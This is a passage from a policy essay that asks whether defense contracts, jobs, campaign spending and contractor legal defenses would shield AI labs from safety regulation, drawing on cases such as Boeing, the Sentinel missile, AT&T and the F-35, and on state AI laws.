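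A second scandal overlapped with the first. Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career purchasing official, had handled dozens of Boeing contracts while the company hired her daughter and future son-in-law and then recruited her. She admitted that the favors had influenced her decisions. She and Boeing's chief financial officer pleaded guilty, and the Air Force canceled a $23 billion deal to lease tanker aircraft. Boeing settled both matters in 2006 for $615 million, then a record for procurement fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. In 2011, Boeing won a new competition to build the Air Force's tankers.

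The victim of these frauds was the Pentagon. The 737 MAX case is closer to AI safety, because Boeing deceived a safety regulator about a product the public used. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to a conspiracy to defraud the United States, in which employees misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software that played a part in both crashes. Prosecutors filed a charge but agreed to drop it if the company kept to the terms of a settlement for three years.

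In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July and was soon talking to the Pentagon about how to keep its defense contracts, according to Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon waiver* (2024). Federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. By May 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, had dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed an agreement not to prosecute. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out these steps.

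Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation for the families, and safety measures. It would choose its own compliance consultant, whereas the earlier deal had required an independent monitor for three years. O'Connor agreed with the families that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as FlightGlobal reported, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, turned down the families' petitions in March 2026 and declined to rehear them in May, so the prosecutors' decision to drop the case stood.

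Boeing's defense work can't by itself explain why prosecutors demanded a guilty plea in 2024 and gave up on one in 2025, because Boeing was just as important to the military in both years. A new administration that was less interested in prosecuting companies is the more obvious cause. A conviction would certainly have complicated Boeing's defense contracts, though The Spokesman-Review noted that agencies could have waived any restrictions. Two months before the deal, the president announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47. The timing is suggestive, but it would be hard to prove that one decision led to the other.

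The FAA did regulate the plane. It grounded the 737 MAX later than the authorities in China and Europe did, but kept it out of service for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars. After a panel blew off an airliner in flight in January 2024, the FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing production. Boeing's shareholders lost far more from the FAA's restrictions than from anything the prosecutors did.

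### The Nunn–McCurdy law and the Sentinel missile

A contractor can also escape the consequences of doing a job badly. Congress tried to limit this in 1982 with the Nunn–McCurdy Act, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. It applies to the largest weapons programs and measures the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft, against two earlier estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds:

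| Type of breach | Rise over the current estimate | Rise over the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to notify Congress. Since 2009, the defense secretary has had to terminate a program after a critical breach unless he or his delegate certifies to Congress that the program is essential to national security, no cheaper alternative would do the job, the new cost estimate is reasonable, the program is a higher priority than those losing funding to pay for it, and its managers can control the costs. A program that survives must restructure and pass its most recent major approval again.

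On January 18, 2024, the Air Force reported a critical cost breach in the Sentinel program, under which Northrop Grumman is developing a nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III. Northrop had been the only bidder since Boeing dropped out of the competition in 2019. By July 2024, the Pentagon's estimate of the total cost had reached $140.9 billion, 81% more than the September 2020 estimate of about $78 billion. Adjusting for future inflation could bring the total to $202 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

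William LaPlante, the Pentagon's top purchasing official, certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. He withdrew its approval to enter full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The Department of Defense expected the restructuring to delay the missile by several years. Most of the extra cost came from the launch sites and their conversion, so Northrop can reasonably say that much of the overrun didn't come from its missile. Still, the company kept a program that had nearly doubled in price. Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, complained that the review didn't cover whether the country needed as many land-based missiles as it has.

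LaPlante could have decided otherwise, but he worked for the department that wanted the missile. POGO calls the process a "simple box-checking exercise", and the numbers mostly support that description. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical. In those years at least three programs ended soon after a critical breach: a Navy missile defense system in 2001, an Army scout helicopter in 2008 and a new fleet of presidential helicopters in 2009. That is about one cancellation for every 13 critical breaches, though the true number of cancellations may be somewhat higher, since some programs continue for a few years before they are cancelled.

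Nunn–McCurdy shows how an "essential to national security" finding works when the buyer makes it about its own purchase. It is much weaker evidence of whether anyone enforces the law against contractors, because going over budget isn't illegal. Many breaches happen because the Pentagon orders fewer units, which spreads the same development cost over fewer of them. Nunn–McCurdy also doesn't reach today's AI labs, because it covers programs expected to cost more than about $525 million in research or $3 billion in procurement (in 2020 dollars), and each lab's 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million.

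### A weapon that the Pentagon canceled

Essential programs are sometimes canceled. One of the biggest was the A-12, a stealth attack plane that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy. The fleet was expected to cost more than $50 billion. The Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, days before the Gulf War, because the plane was overweight, late and far over budget. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, had refused to ask Congress to bail it out when nobody could tell him the final price.

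Cheney canceled the A-12 even though McDonnell Douglas was one of the country's largest contractors and the plane was supposed to be the future of naval aviation. The Navy also declared the companies in default, which meant that it owed them no further money, and it wanted back more than $1 billion it had already paid.

The companies did well enough afterwards. They sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 2011 and ended in 2014 with a settlement worth about $400 million in aircraft and credits. Meanwhile, the Navy still needed an attack plane, and in 1992 it hired McDonnell Douglas to develop the larger F/A-18 that became the Super Hornet. The government was willing to cancel the plane, but it still needed people who could build planes. Defense work protects a company more than any of its products, so officials might withdraw an AI lab's dangerous model and still protect the lab.

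### The two AT&T cases

In the examples so far, the government was deciding how to treat companies that had sold it something. Antitrust cases show more clearly whether defense work protects a company from regulation, because the violation is unrelated to the military contract. AT&T, which once ran nearly the whole American phone system, sought this protection twice, a generation apart.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. AT&T managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and was developing Nike anti-aircraft missiles. During the Korean War, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett asked for the case to be postponed. In 1953 his successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, that a breakup would harm national defense. The letter drew heavily on text AT&T had supplied. Brownell then privately suggested to AT&T's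 top lawyer that the company look for concessions that would do it no real injury.

The case ended in a settlement in January 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric. It had to license thousands of patents to other companies and stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service and government work. These terms kept AT&T out of the computer industry and gave competitors access to its inventions. But the Justice Department had sued for a breakup, and it settled without one after the Pentagon asked it to.

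The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the case was at trial when the Reagan administration took office in 1981. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces, and urged the department to drop the suit. The Pentagon's argument was, if anything, stronger than in 1953, because the military now ran much of its communications over AT&T's lines. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, said publicly that he would litigate the case "to the eyeballs".

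He did, and the attorney general couldn't overrule him because he had recused himself, having once sat on the board of an AT&T subsidiary. The president didn't step in. In September 1981 the trial judge, Harold Greene, refused to throw out the case. AT&T settled in January 1982, agreeing to give up its 22 local telephone companies. A short clause in the settlement addressed the Pentagon's main worry by requiring the new local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

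By the time of the second case, competitors such as MCI offered long-distance service, so it was easier to imagine a world without a single telephone company. The government had also presented most of its evidence in open court, which made it embarrassing to drop the case quietly. But much depended on Baxter, who had a firm theory of why AT&T should be broken up and no superior both able and willing to stop him. A plea from the Pentagon can be very effective, but only with an official who has some reason to listen. If Brownell's department had handled the second case, it might well have ended like the first.

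### Which kinds of protection the record supports

Softened penalties for defense contractors are well documented. Karpoff and his colleagues found that unranked contractors lost government business when the big ones did not, and POGO found one brief suspension among 16 convicted companies. This is the protection an AI lab could most plausibly expect from the Pentagon, since the Pentagon itself decides whether to keep buying. It depends heavily on the lack of a substitute, as the two rocket companies show, and no lab yet has the position Boeing had on the West Coast in 2003.

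There is less evidence of non-enforcement, apart from the 1956 AT&T settlement and perhaps the Boeing dismissal. Regulators outside the Pentagon have often been tough on major contractors. General Electric was one of the military's main suppliers of jet engines, and its suspension in the early 1990s lasted only five days. But in 1999 it agreed to spend $250 million to clean up pollution around one of its Massachusetts plants, in a settlement with the federal government and two states. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered it to clean up the Hudson River as well, at an estimated cost of $460 million. These cases may be a better guide than the suspension figures to whether a state attorney general would sue an AI lab.

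Defense contractors have received only scattered exemptions. Congress freed many suppliers from certifying their prices, and GAO noted that Missile Defense Agency programs did not report any Nunn–McCurdy cost breaches. Courts and Congress have also given military suppliers liability defenses, which are broader and could matter more to an AI lab.

The evidence is weakest for protection by Congress. Legislators have fought for weapons programs, often because contractors spread the subcontracts across many districts, but that is different from voting down a safety or antitrust law on a contractor's behalf. In the biggest cases, Congress played little part, and a few executive branch officials made the decisions that protected these companies. Several of those officials could easily have decided the other way.

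## Whether jobs in congressional districts would protect AI labs

People who think Congress protects the big defense contractors usually argue that a contractor with suppliers in nearly every state has support in nearly every delegation, because cutting the contractor's program would eliminate jobs in the places its members represent. Skeptics answer that the companies exaggerate the number of jobs, and that Congress has ended programs with suppliers almost everywhere. Even if the skeptics are wrong, AI labs are poorly placed to get this kind of protection, because they employ few people in few places and many Americans don't want the data centers that the labs need.

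### The F-35

The standard example is the F-35, the fighter jet that Lockheed Martin builds for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Lockheed chooses most of the suppliers and publishes figures on how many jobs they provide, which members of Congress can cite when they defend the program's budget. Lockheed Martin (2020) listed more than 1,800 suppliers in 48 states and Puerto Rico, so a legislator from almost any state could name a local company that would lose business if the military bought fewer planes.

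Lockheed's job figures for the F-35 are disputed. In early 2014 the company claimed 125,000 jobs in 46 states, which the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014) broke down into 32,500 direct and 92,500 indirect jobs, or nearly three indirect jobs for each direct one. Hartung (2014), in *Promising the Sky*, a report for the Center for International Policy, argued that other studies in the field used much lower ratios. He put the total at 50,000 to 60,000 jobs, according to NTU's *New Report Raises Doubts about F-35 Jobs Claims*. If Lockheed's count of direct jobs was right, Hartung's total implies less than one indirect job for each direct one.

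Lockheed's claims have grown since then. Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* now gives more than 290,000 jobs and $72 billion a year, and attributes these figures to an independent estimate by the consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory. The consultancy's earlier estimate of $65 billion was not very independent, because Lockheed briefed it on its method and supplied the data on Lockheed's spending with suppliers. More than half of the $65 billion was indirect activity elsewhere in the economy.

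For fiscal years 2018 to 2021, the Pentagon asked for about 300 F-35s and Congress funded more than 70 extra. This counts against the argument in Hartung's *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn't Working Anymore* (2014) that there weren't enough F-35 jobs in enough key places to decide funding votes. But jobs weren't the only reason to add planes. The military services send Congress lists of what they would buy with more money, and those lists often included F-35s.

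In two other votes, members of Congress cut programs despite the jobs they supported. Lockheed said that its older fighter, the F-22, supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more F-22s, after President Obama threatened a veto. General Electric was developing a second type of engine for the F-35 in Ohio, and Congress funded the engine for several years although the Pentagon didn't want it. In February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to stop funding it, only weeks after John Boehner, an Ohio Republican who supported the engine, had become Speaker. Jobs seem to help a program most when the military also wants it, and much less when the president and the defense secretary are determined to end it.

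### Whether federal money follows power in Congress

The evidence for the broader idea that members of Congress steer federal money home is weaker than its reputation suggests. Across nearly every domestic program over 21 years, committee chairs, party leaders and members of the majority got larger shares for their districts only sporadically, while members of the president's party did so much more consistently. During the Second World War, a state's existing factories strongly predicted how many war contracts it won, while its importance in the presidential election predicted this weakly at best.

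Some findings point the other way. *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds* found that after Democrats won control of Congress in the 2006 election, agencies gave larger contracts to Democratic districts. Agencies whose programs had scored badly in the Bush administration's reviews favored those districts more. The agencies seem to have been seeking goodwill from the people who set their budgets, rather than responding to legislators' demands for contracts. For defense, cause and effect are also hard to separate, because members with military bases and factories at home tend to seek seats on the armed services committees.

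The evidence on campaign money is stronger. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016), in *Political Influence and Government Investment*, matched 931 publicly traded companies to $1.0 trillion in federal contracts from 2001 to 2010. Companies that give to politicians differ from companies that don't, so the researchers looked at close elections, where chance largely decides who wins. They scored each company by the number of narrow winners it had supported minus the number of narrow losers.

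Each additional point made a company 2.0% more likely to receive a contract and 2.1% more likely to receive one with weak monitoring. The effects were 2.9 to 7 times larger when the winner sat on one of the committees most involved in allocating contracts. They were about the same size whether or not the company had operations in the politician's district or state, though this isn't settled, because other research has found that local politicians matter most. If it holds, a company can get much of the benefit of a local factory by donating to politicians.

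Ağca and Igan (2023), in *The Lion's Share*, studied the rise in defense spending after September 2001. Contracts grew by 47% for defense firms that lobbied and by 11% for those that didn't, according to the online magazine ProMarket. The gain went mostly to firms with limited ability to do the work efficiently, which suggests that connections mattered more than merit. Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024), in *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, found in worldwide data that politically connected firms win more and larger contracts.

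All of this research measures contracts won. The closest it comes to measuring protection from regulation is weaker monitoring of a contract, which concerns the government's own purchases. Voters are also much more likely to notice when a member of Congress votes against a safety law than when one helps a company with a contract.

### Where the labs' people and revenue are

Lockheed employs about 120,000 people. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands each, and both have their headquarters in San Francisco, most of which is a single congressional district. A lab has no equivalent of the F-35's 1,800 suppliers making parts in small towns.

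The labs also depend far less on the government. Dubach compares the share of revenue that several companies earn from it:

| Company | Government share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% |
| RTX | 55% |
| Palantir | 53.7% |
| Boeing (defense only) | 35.8% |
| OpenAI | 5% |
| Anthropic | 2% |

He gives no source for the two labs' figures. The one for Anthropic looks high because the company's 2025 Pentagon award was worth less than 1% of its revenue, though sales to intelligence and civilian agencies could account for some of the difference. Even if his figures are far off, the contrast with Lockheed would hold. If a lab with 5,000 employees lost government business worth 5% of its revenue and cut its staff in proportion, 250 people would lose their jobs. Most of them would probably be in California, so hardly any members of Congress would hear about the cuts from constituents.

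xAI is a partial exception because it belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites and has large operations in California, Texas and Florida. SpaceX has the kind of jobs and defense business that could win it friends in Congress, but it would have them without xAI's models.

The labs' jobs may matter more in Sacramento, since California also enforces one of the main AI safety laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the current law, noting in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who represented the labs' home city of San Francisco, wrote both bills. The industry's importance to California may have helped soften the law, but it didn't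 prevent one. Defense work played no obvious part in either decision.

### Mississippi's case for xAI

Data centers are the one part of the AI business that could spread jobs widely, because their need for land and electricity draws them to places with no other connection to AI. The clearest use of the jobs argument for a lab came from Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, where xAI is building data centers. In June 2026 he wrote to a federal court hearing a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power them. He said stopping the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy". According to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, he wrote that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers.

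When Reeves announced the project in January, the Mississippi governor's office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) gave a smaller figure, "hundreds of permanent jobs". Both numbers could be right if the larger one includes construction workers, since building a data center takes far more people than running one. But permanent jobs matter more to a politician who hopes to be in office in five years. Even if "hundreds" means 900, Hartung's skeptical estimate for the F-35 is more than 50 times larger, and the data center would have cost over $22 million per permanent job.

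The state also exempted the project's computing equipment and software from sales and use tax, and the city and county agreed to accept negotiated fees in place of ordinary taxes. Reeves's office still expected the project to help pay for schools, police and parks.

Reeves added that a shutdown would threaten national security, but his economic argument would have been the same for a car factory. His argument also fit this case unusually well, because the plaintiffs wanted to cut off the data centers' power. A lab facing a $1 million fine for hiding a safety incident could hardly claim that the penalty would eliminate jobs in Mississippi. The lab could make that argument only against a rule that stopped it from releasing or running a model, and even then the link to a particular town would be weak, since a data center can run other models. In November, Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi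 Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that the court had declined to end the case.

### Voters against data centers

Many people living near the Southaven site wanted the turbines gone. Residents called the noise intolerable, and some brought a class action of their own, saying the noise cost them sleep and lowered the value of their homes. By September xAI was offering to buy out residents who agreed not to join a lawsuit against it, according to *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (Ireland, 2026).

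A factory that makes F-35 parts gives its town jobs, while taxpayers across the country share the cost. With a data center, much of the benefit goes to users and shareholders elsewhere, and the neighbors get the noise and fear higher electricity bills. The politics that protect the F-35 can therefore work against an AI lab.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting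 Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also describes anger over pollution.

The 40 victories overstate the opposition, because places where opponents are organized enough to force a vote are not typical. The national polling is stronger evidence. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

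Texas is the most important test of whether construction jobs make politicians loyal, because so much of the construction is there. Its sites include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, a planned 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic. The jobs did not have that effect on the state's leading politicians. In September, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of the building and wanted a moratorium until the legislature had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the exemption could cost a projected $3.3 billion.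 Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers.

Abbott probably lost for several reasons, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) claims only that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, not that it decided them. Voters who oppose a data center also don't necessarily support safety rules for the models inside it. A member of Congress could campaign against the local data center and then vote to override California's law, and few voters might see a contradiction. But for now, a lab that defended itself by pointing to its data centers would remind many legislators of something their voters dislike.

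### Campaign money in place of jobs

Even if the labs can't offer jobs, they and their investors can spend money on elections. Most of that money in 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

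But the industry was divided. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and set out to punish lawmakers who push state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

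The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally, though other state legislators may have noticed that sponsoring an AI law could hurt them politically.

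After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

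Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, also did poorly in the midterms. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White argues that much of such a group's influence comes from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

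The AI networks would score poorly for 2026 under Brogaard and colleagues' method, which gives a company no credit for supporting candidates in safe seats and lowers its score for supporting a narrow loser. The comparison is rough because they studied companies' contributions to candidates, not independent spending by super PACs. Money spent on safe seats may still buy access to members who will serve for decades. But Democrats will run the next Congress, and after the election Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

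Defense contracts had little to do with any of this, and Anthropic supported the side that wants more regulation both before and after it lost its military business. Campaign money may have more effect in the states that write AI safety rules, where a few hundred thousand dollars goes further than in a Senate race. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides were already paying for state campaigns by August.

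## Legal exemptions that come with defense work

Jobs and campaign money protect a company by persuading officials to go easy on it. A legal exemption for military suppliers would protect an AI lab without any persuasion, but lawyers disagree about how far the law exempts them. Contractors have long argued that companies doing the government's work should share some of its legal immunity. If they are right, a defense contract can change what the law requires of a lab, but otherwise it mostly changes how officials treat the lab.

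In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on an ambitious version of the argument. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the American engineering company Fluor had set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army concluded that Fluor's poor supervision of the man was the main cause. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court blocked the suit, holding that in wartime nobody can bring state-law claims over combat activities against a contractor under military command, even one that disobeyed the military's instructions.

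The Supreme Court rejected that rule, six to three, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that neither the Constitution nor any statute barred the suit, and that states can regulate federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company" unless a statute prevents it. He relied partly on a 1943 case in which Pennsylvania enforced its milk-price rules against a dealer supplying soldiers on a military base.

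California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the same reports from every large AI developer, whether or not it sells to the Pentagon. To be exempt, a lab needs a more specific legal basis than its status as a defense contractor.

### How far states can go

The phrase "the same terms" limits states as well as contractors. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for people who had worked for federal contractors at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to win compensation for illness. The law did not apply to other employers in the state. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it discriminated against the federal government and its contractors. By the same reasoning, California could not demand extra safety reports only from labs that supply the Pentagon, even if it had good reason to worry about them. A successful challenge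 removes only the special rule, so the ordinary ones still apply.

A state law that applies to everyone can still be unconstitutional if it gives the state control over a federal operation. California banned private prisons and detention centers, and in 2022 the federal appeals court that covers the state found the ban probably unconstitutional as applied to immigration detention, because it would have let California override a federal decision to hold people in private facilities. A state law that banned a lab from running a model the military depends on might be unconstitutional for the same reason. This argument is much weaker against current state AI laws, because requirements such as incident reporting don't stop the Pentagon from doing anything.

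Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in Hencely's case with two colleagues, thought the Constitution gives power over war only to the federal government. He feared that lawyers would cross-examine commanders and that jurors would second-guess the Army. Those worries would be at least as strong in a state lawsuit over a model that had helped choose targets. Thomas answered that Congress could step in, and that it had already expressly protected some contractors from lawsuits, including those in the atomic weapons testing program. A lab that wants similar immunity would have to ask Congress for it.

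### Conduct that the government ordered

A contractor has a good defense when someone sues it for doing exactly what the government told it to do. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River under federal orders had washed away part of its neighbors' land, and the Supreme Court held that it owed them nothing. The defense fails if the contractor went beyond its orders. Earlier in 2026, in a case about the private prison company GEO Group, the Court held that the defense protects a contractor from liability but not from being sued, so a contractor whose defense is rejected before trial can't appeal until the trial is over. A contractor acting under a federal officer's direction can often move a state-court case to federal court, but the same state law usually still applies there.

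Makers of military equipment have their own version, the government contractor defense, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a manufacturer can defeat a state-law claim about a faulty design if it proves three things:

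1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

This defense fits AI models badly. It generally doesn't cover a model that the government buys off the shelf, and much of what the Pentagon uses for office work is close to the commercial product. Even for a customized model, nobody writes precise specifications for how it will respond to every request. The third condition also excludes a lab that hid a dangerous flaw from the Pentagon instead of warning about it, which is the case critics worry about most.

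A lab could meet the conditions more easily if the Pentagon asked it to remove a particular safeguard. Suppose officials told a lab in writing to remove the training that makes its model refuse certain cyber operations, and the lab complied but warned that the model might attack the wrong computers. If the model then shut down a hospital and the hospital sued, the lab would have a respectable defense. The Pentagon's 2026 demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" was much less specific. It concerned what the military could do with Claude and gave no instructions on how to build it.

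In 2002, Congress extended a similar defense to anti-terrorism products approved by the Department of Homeland Security. It covers sales to private customers, but only for claims arising from an act of terrorism. All of these defenses apply to claims that a contractor's work hurt someone. They would protect a lab from a state fine for a missing safety report only if the federal government had ordered the lab to keep the information secret.

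### Carve-outs in AI laws

Legislatures can create exemptions that courts have refused to create. Most legislatures that have regulated AI have exempted its military uses, but the rules still apply to the rest of the companies' business.

The EU AI Act has a wide exclusion for AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Private companies can rely on it as well as governments, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24*, part of the act's explanatory preamble. The main limit is the word "exclusively". Under the same recital, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the act, and a military system becomes subject to the act if someone later uses it for ordinary policing.

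A lab that offers its model to European businesses is therefore still subject to the act if it also sells the model to an army. A version sold only to the Pentagon isn't on the European market, so the exclusion matters mostly for sales to European armed forces. Even for those sales, it may not remove a frontier lab's main duties, because it covers AI "systems," which the act treats as separate from the general-purpose models they are built on. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, adds that national security is hard to separate from public security and that other laws may limit the exclusion.

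Colorado once had a broad exemption for contractors. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed an AI act, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems, that did not apply to anyone "performing work under, or in connection with" a contract with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA. It also exempted AI systems that the federal government acquired. Neither exemption covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs or housing, and a company had to prove that it qualified. "In connection with" could have been read broadly, perhaps to include commercial research that a lab also used in a Pentagon project.

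Nobody ever used the exemption, because Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing the act on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is lighter for everyone but has no exemption for federal contractors. Its closest equivalent is a clause that excuses companies from disclosures that federal law prohibits. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

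California's exemption is narrower in its wording but probably more useful to a lab. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract forbids a lab from revealing anything about incidents on a classified network, the lab doesn't have to report those incidents, but it still has to publish its safety plan and report everything else. All of the lab's duties under the law remain if the contract doesn't mention reporting or only makes it awkward.

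The California clause is weak because the lab helps write the contract. The clause isn't limited to real secrets, to terms the government insisted on, or even to defense, since a contract with the Department of Agriculture would also count. A lab could ask for a broad confidentiality term and later cite it to the state to avoid reporting. A court might refuse to honor a term that the two sides wrote to defeat the reporting duty, but it would have to find a reason outside the text of the exemption.

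California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, but only two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident depend on that definition. A lab must still report any model theft or loss of control that leads to a death or injury, even if the military was using the model at the time.

California can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require labs to send reports to the state. A Pentagon rule might qualify, but the state's emergency services office would have to approve it first, and breaking the federal rule would then count as breaking the state law.

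The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, but its list of exceptions covers only academic research at accredited colleges and the state's Empire AI research consortium, not federal contracts. A lab relying on a Pentagon secrecy term would have to argue that federal law overrides New York's, which is harder than citing an exemption. If New York accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute, the state still gets copies of the reports.

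### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers the broadest protection against a state fine. Section 707 shields anyone who obeys an order under the act from "damages or penalties" for what results, directly or indirectly, from obeying it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Unlike the defense for equipment makers, this immunity doesn't require the company to have warned anyone. But it covers only violations that result from obeying an order.

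Many Pentagon contracts carry a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which requires the supplier to fill them ahead of other orders. Section 707 protects the supplier if a commercial customer then sues over a late delivery. Courts have sometimes read this protection broadly. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that McDonnell Douglas could be excused for delivering airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because it had put military orders first, partly at officials' informal request. But a priority rating doesn't cover how a lab handles a safety incident, so it wouldn't excuse failing to report one.

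President Trump used the Defense Production Act in April 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading through meatpacking plants. His order told the agriculture secretary to keep meat and poultry companies operating under federal safety guidance. The Agriculture Department followed up with letters but issued no formal production orders. Tyson Foods, one of the largest meatpackers, then argued that it had kept plants open under federal direction, and tried to move lawsuits by the families of dead workers into federal court. Two federal appeals courts refused to allow the move. They found that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but hadn't directed it to, and that much of what the families complained about had happened before the order.

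The 2020 order may have helped employers more through officials' support than through section 707. At about the same time, the Labor Department announced that it would consider supporting employers in court if they had tried in good faith to follow the guidance. The announcement did not change employers' legal duties.

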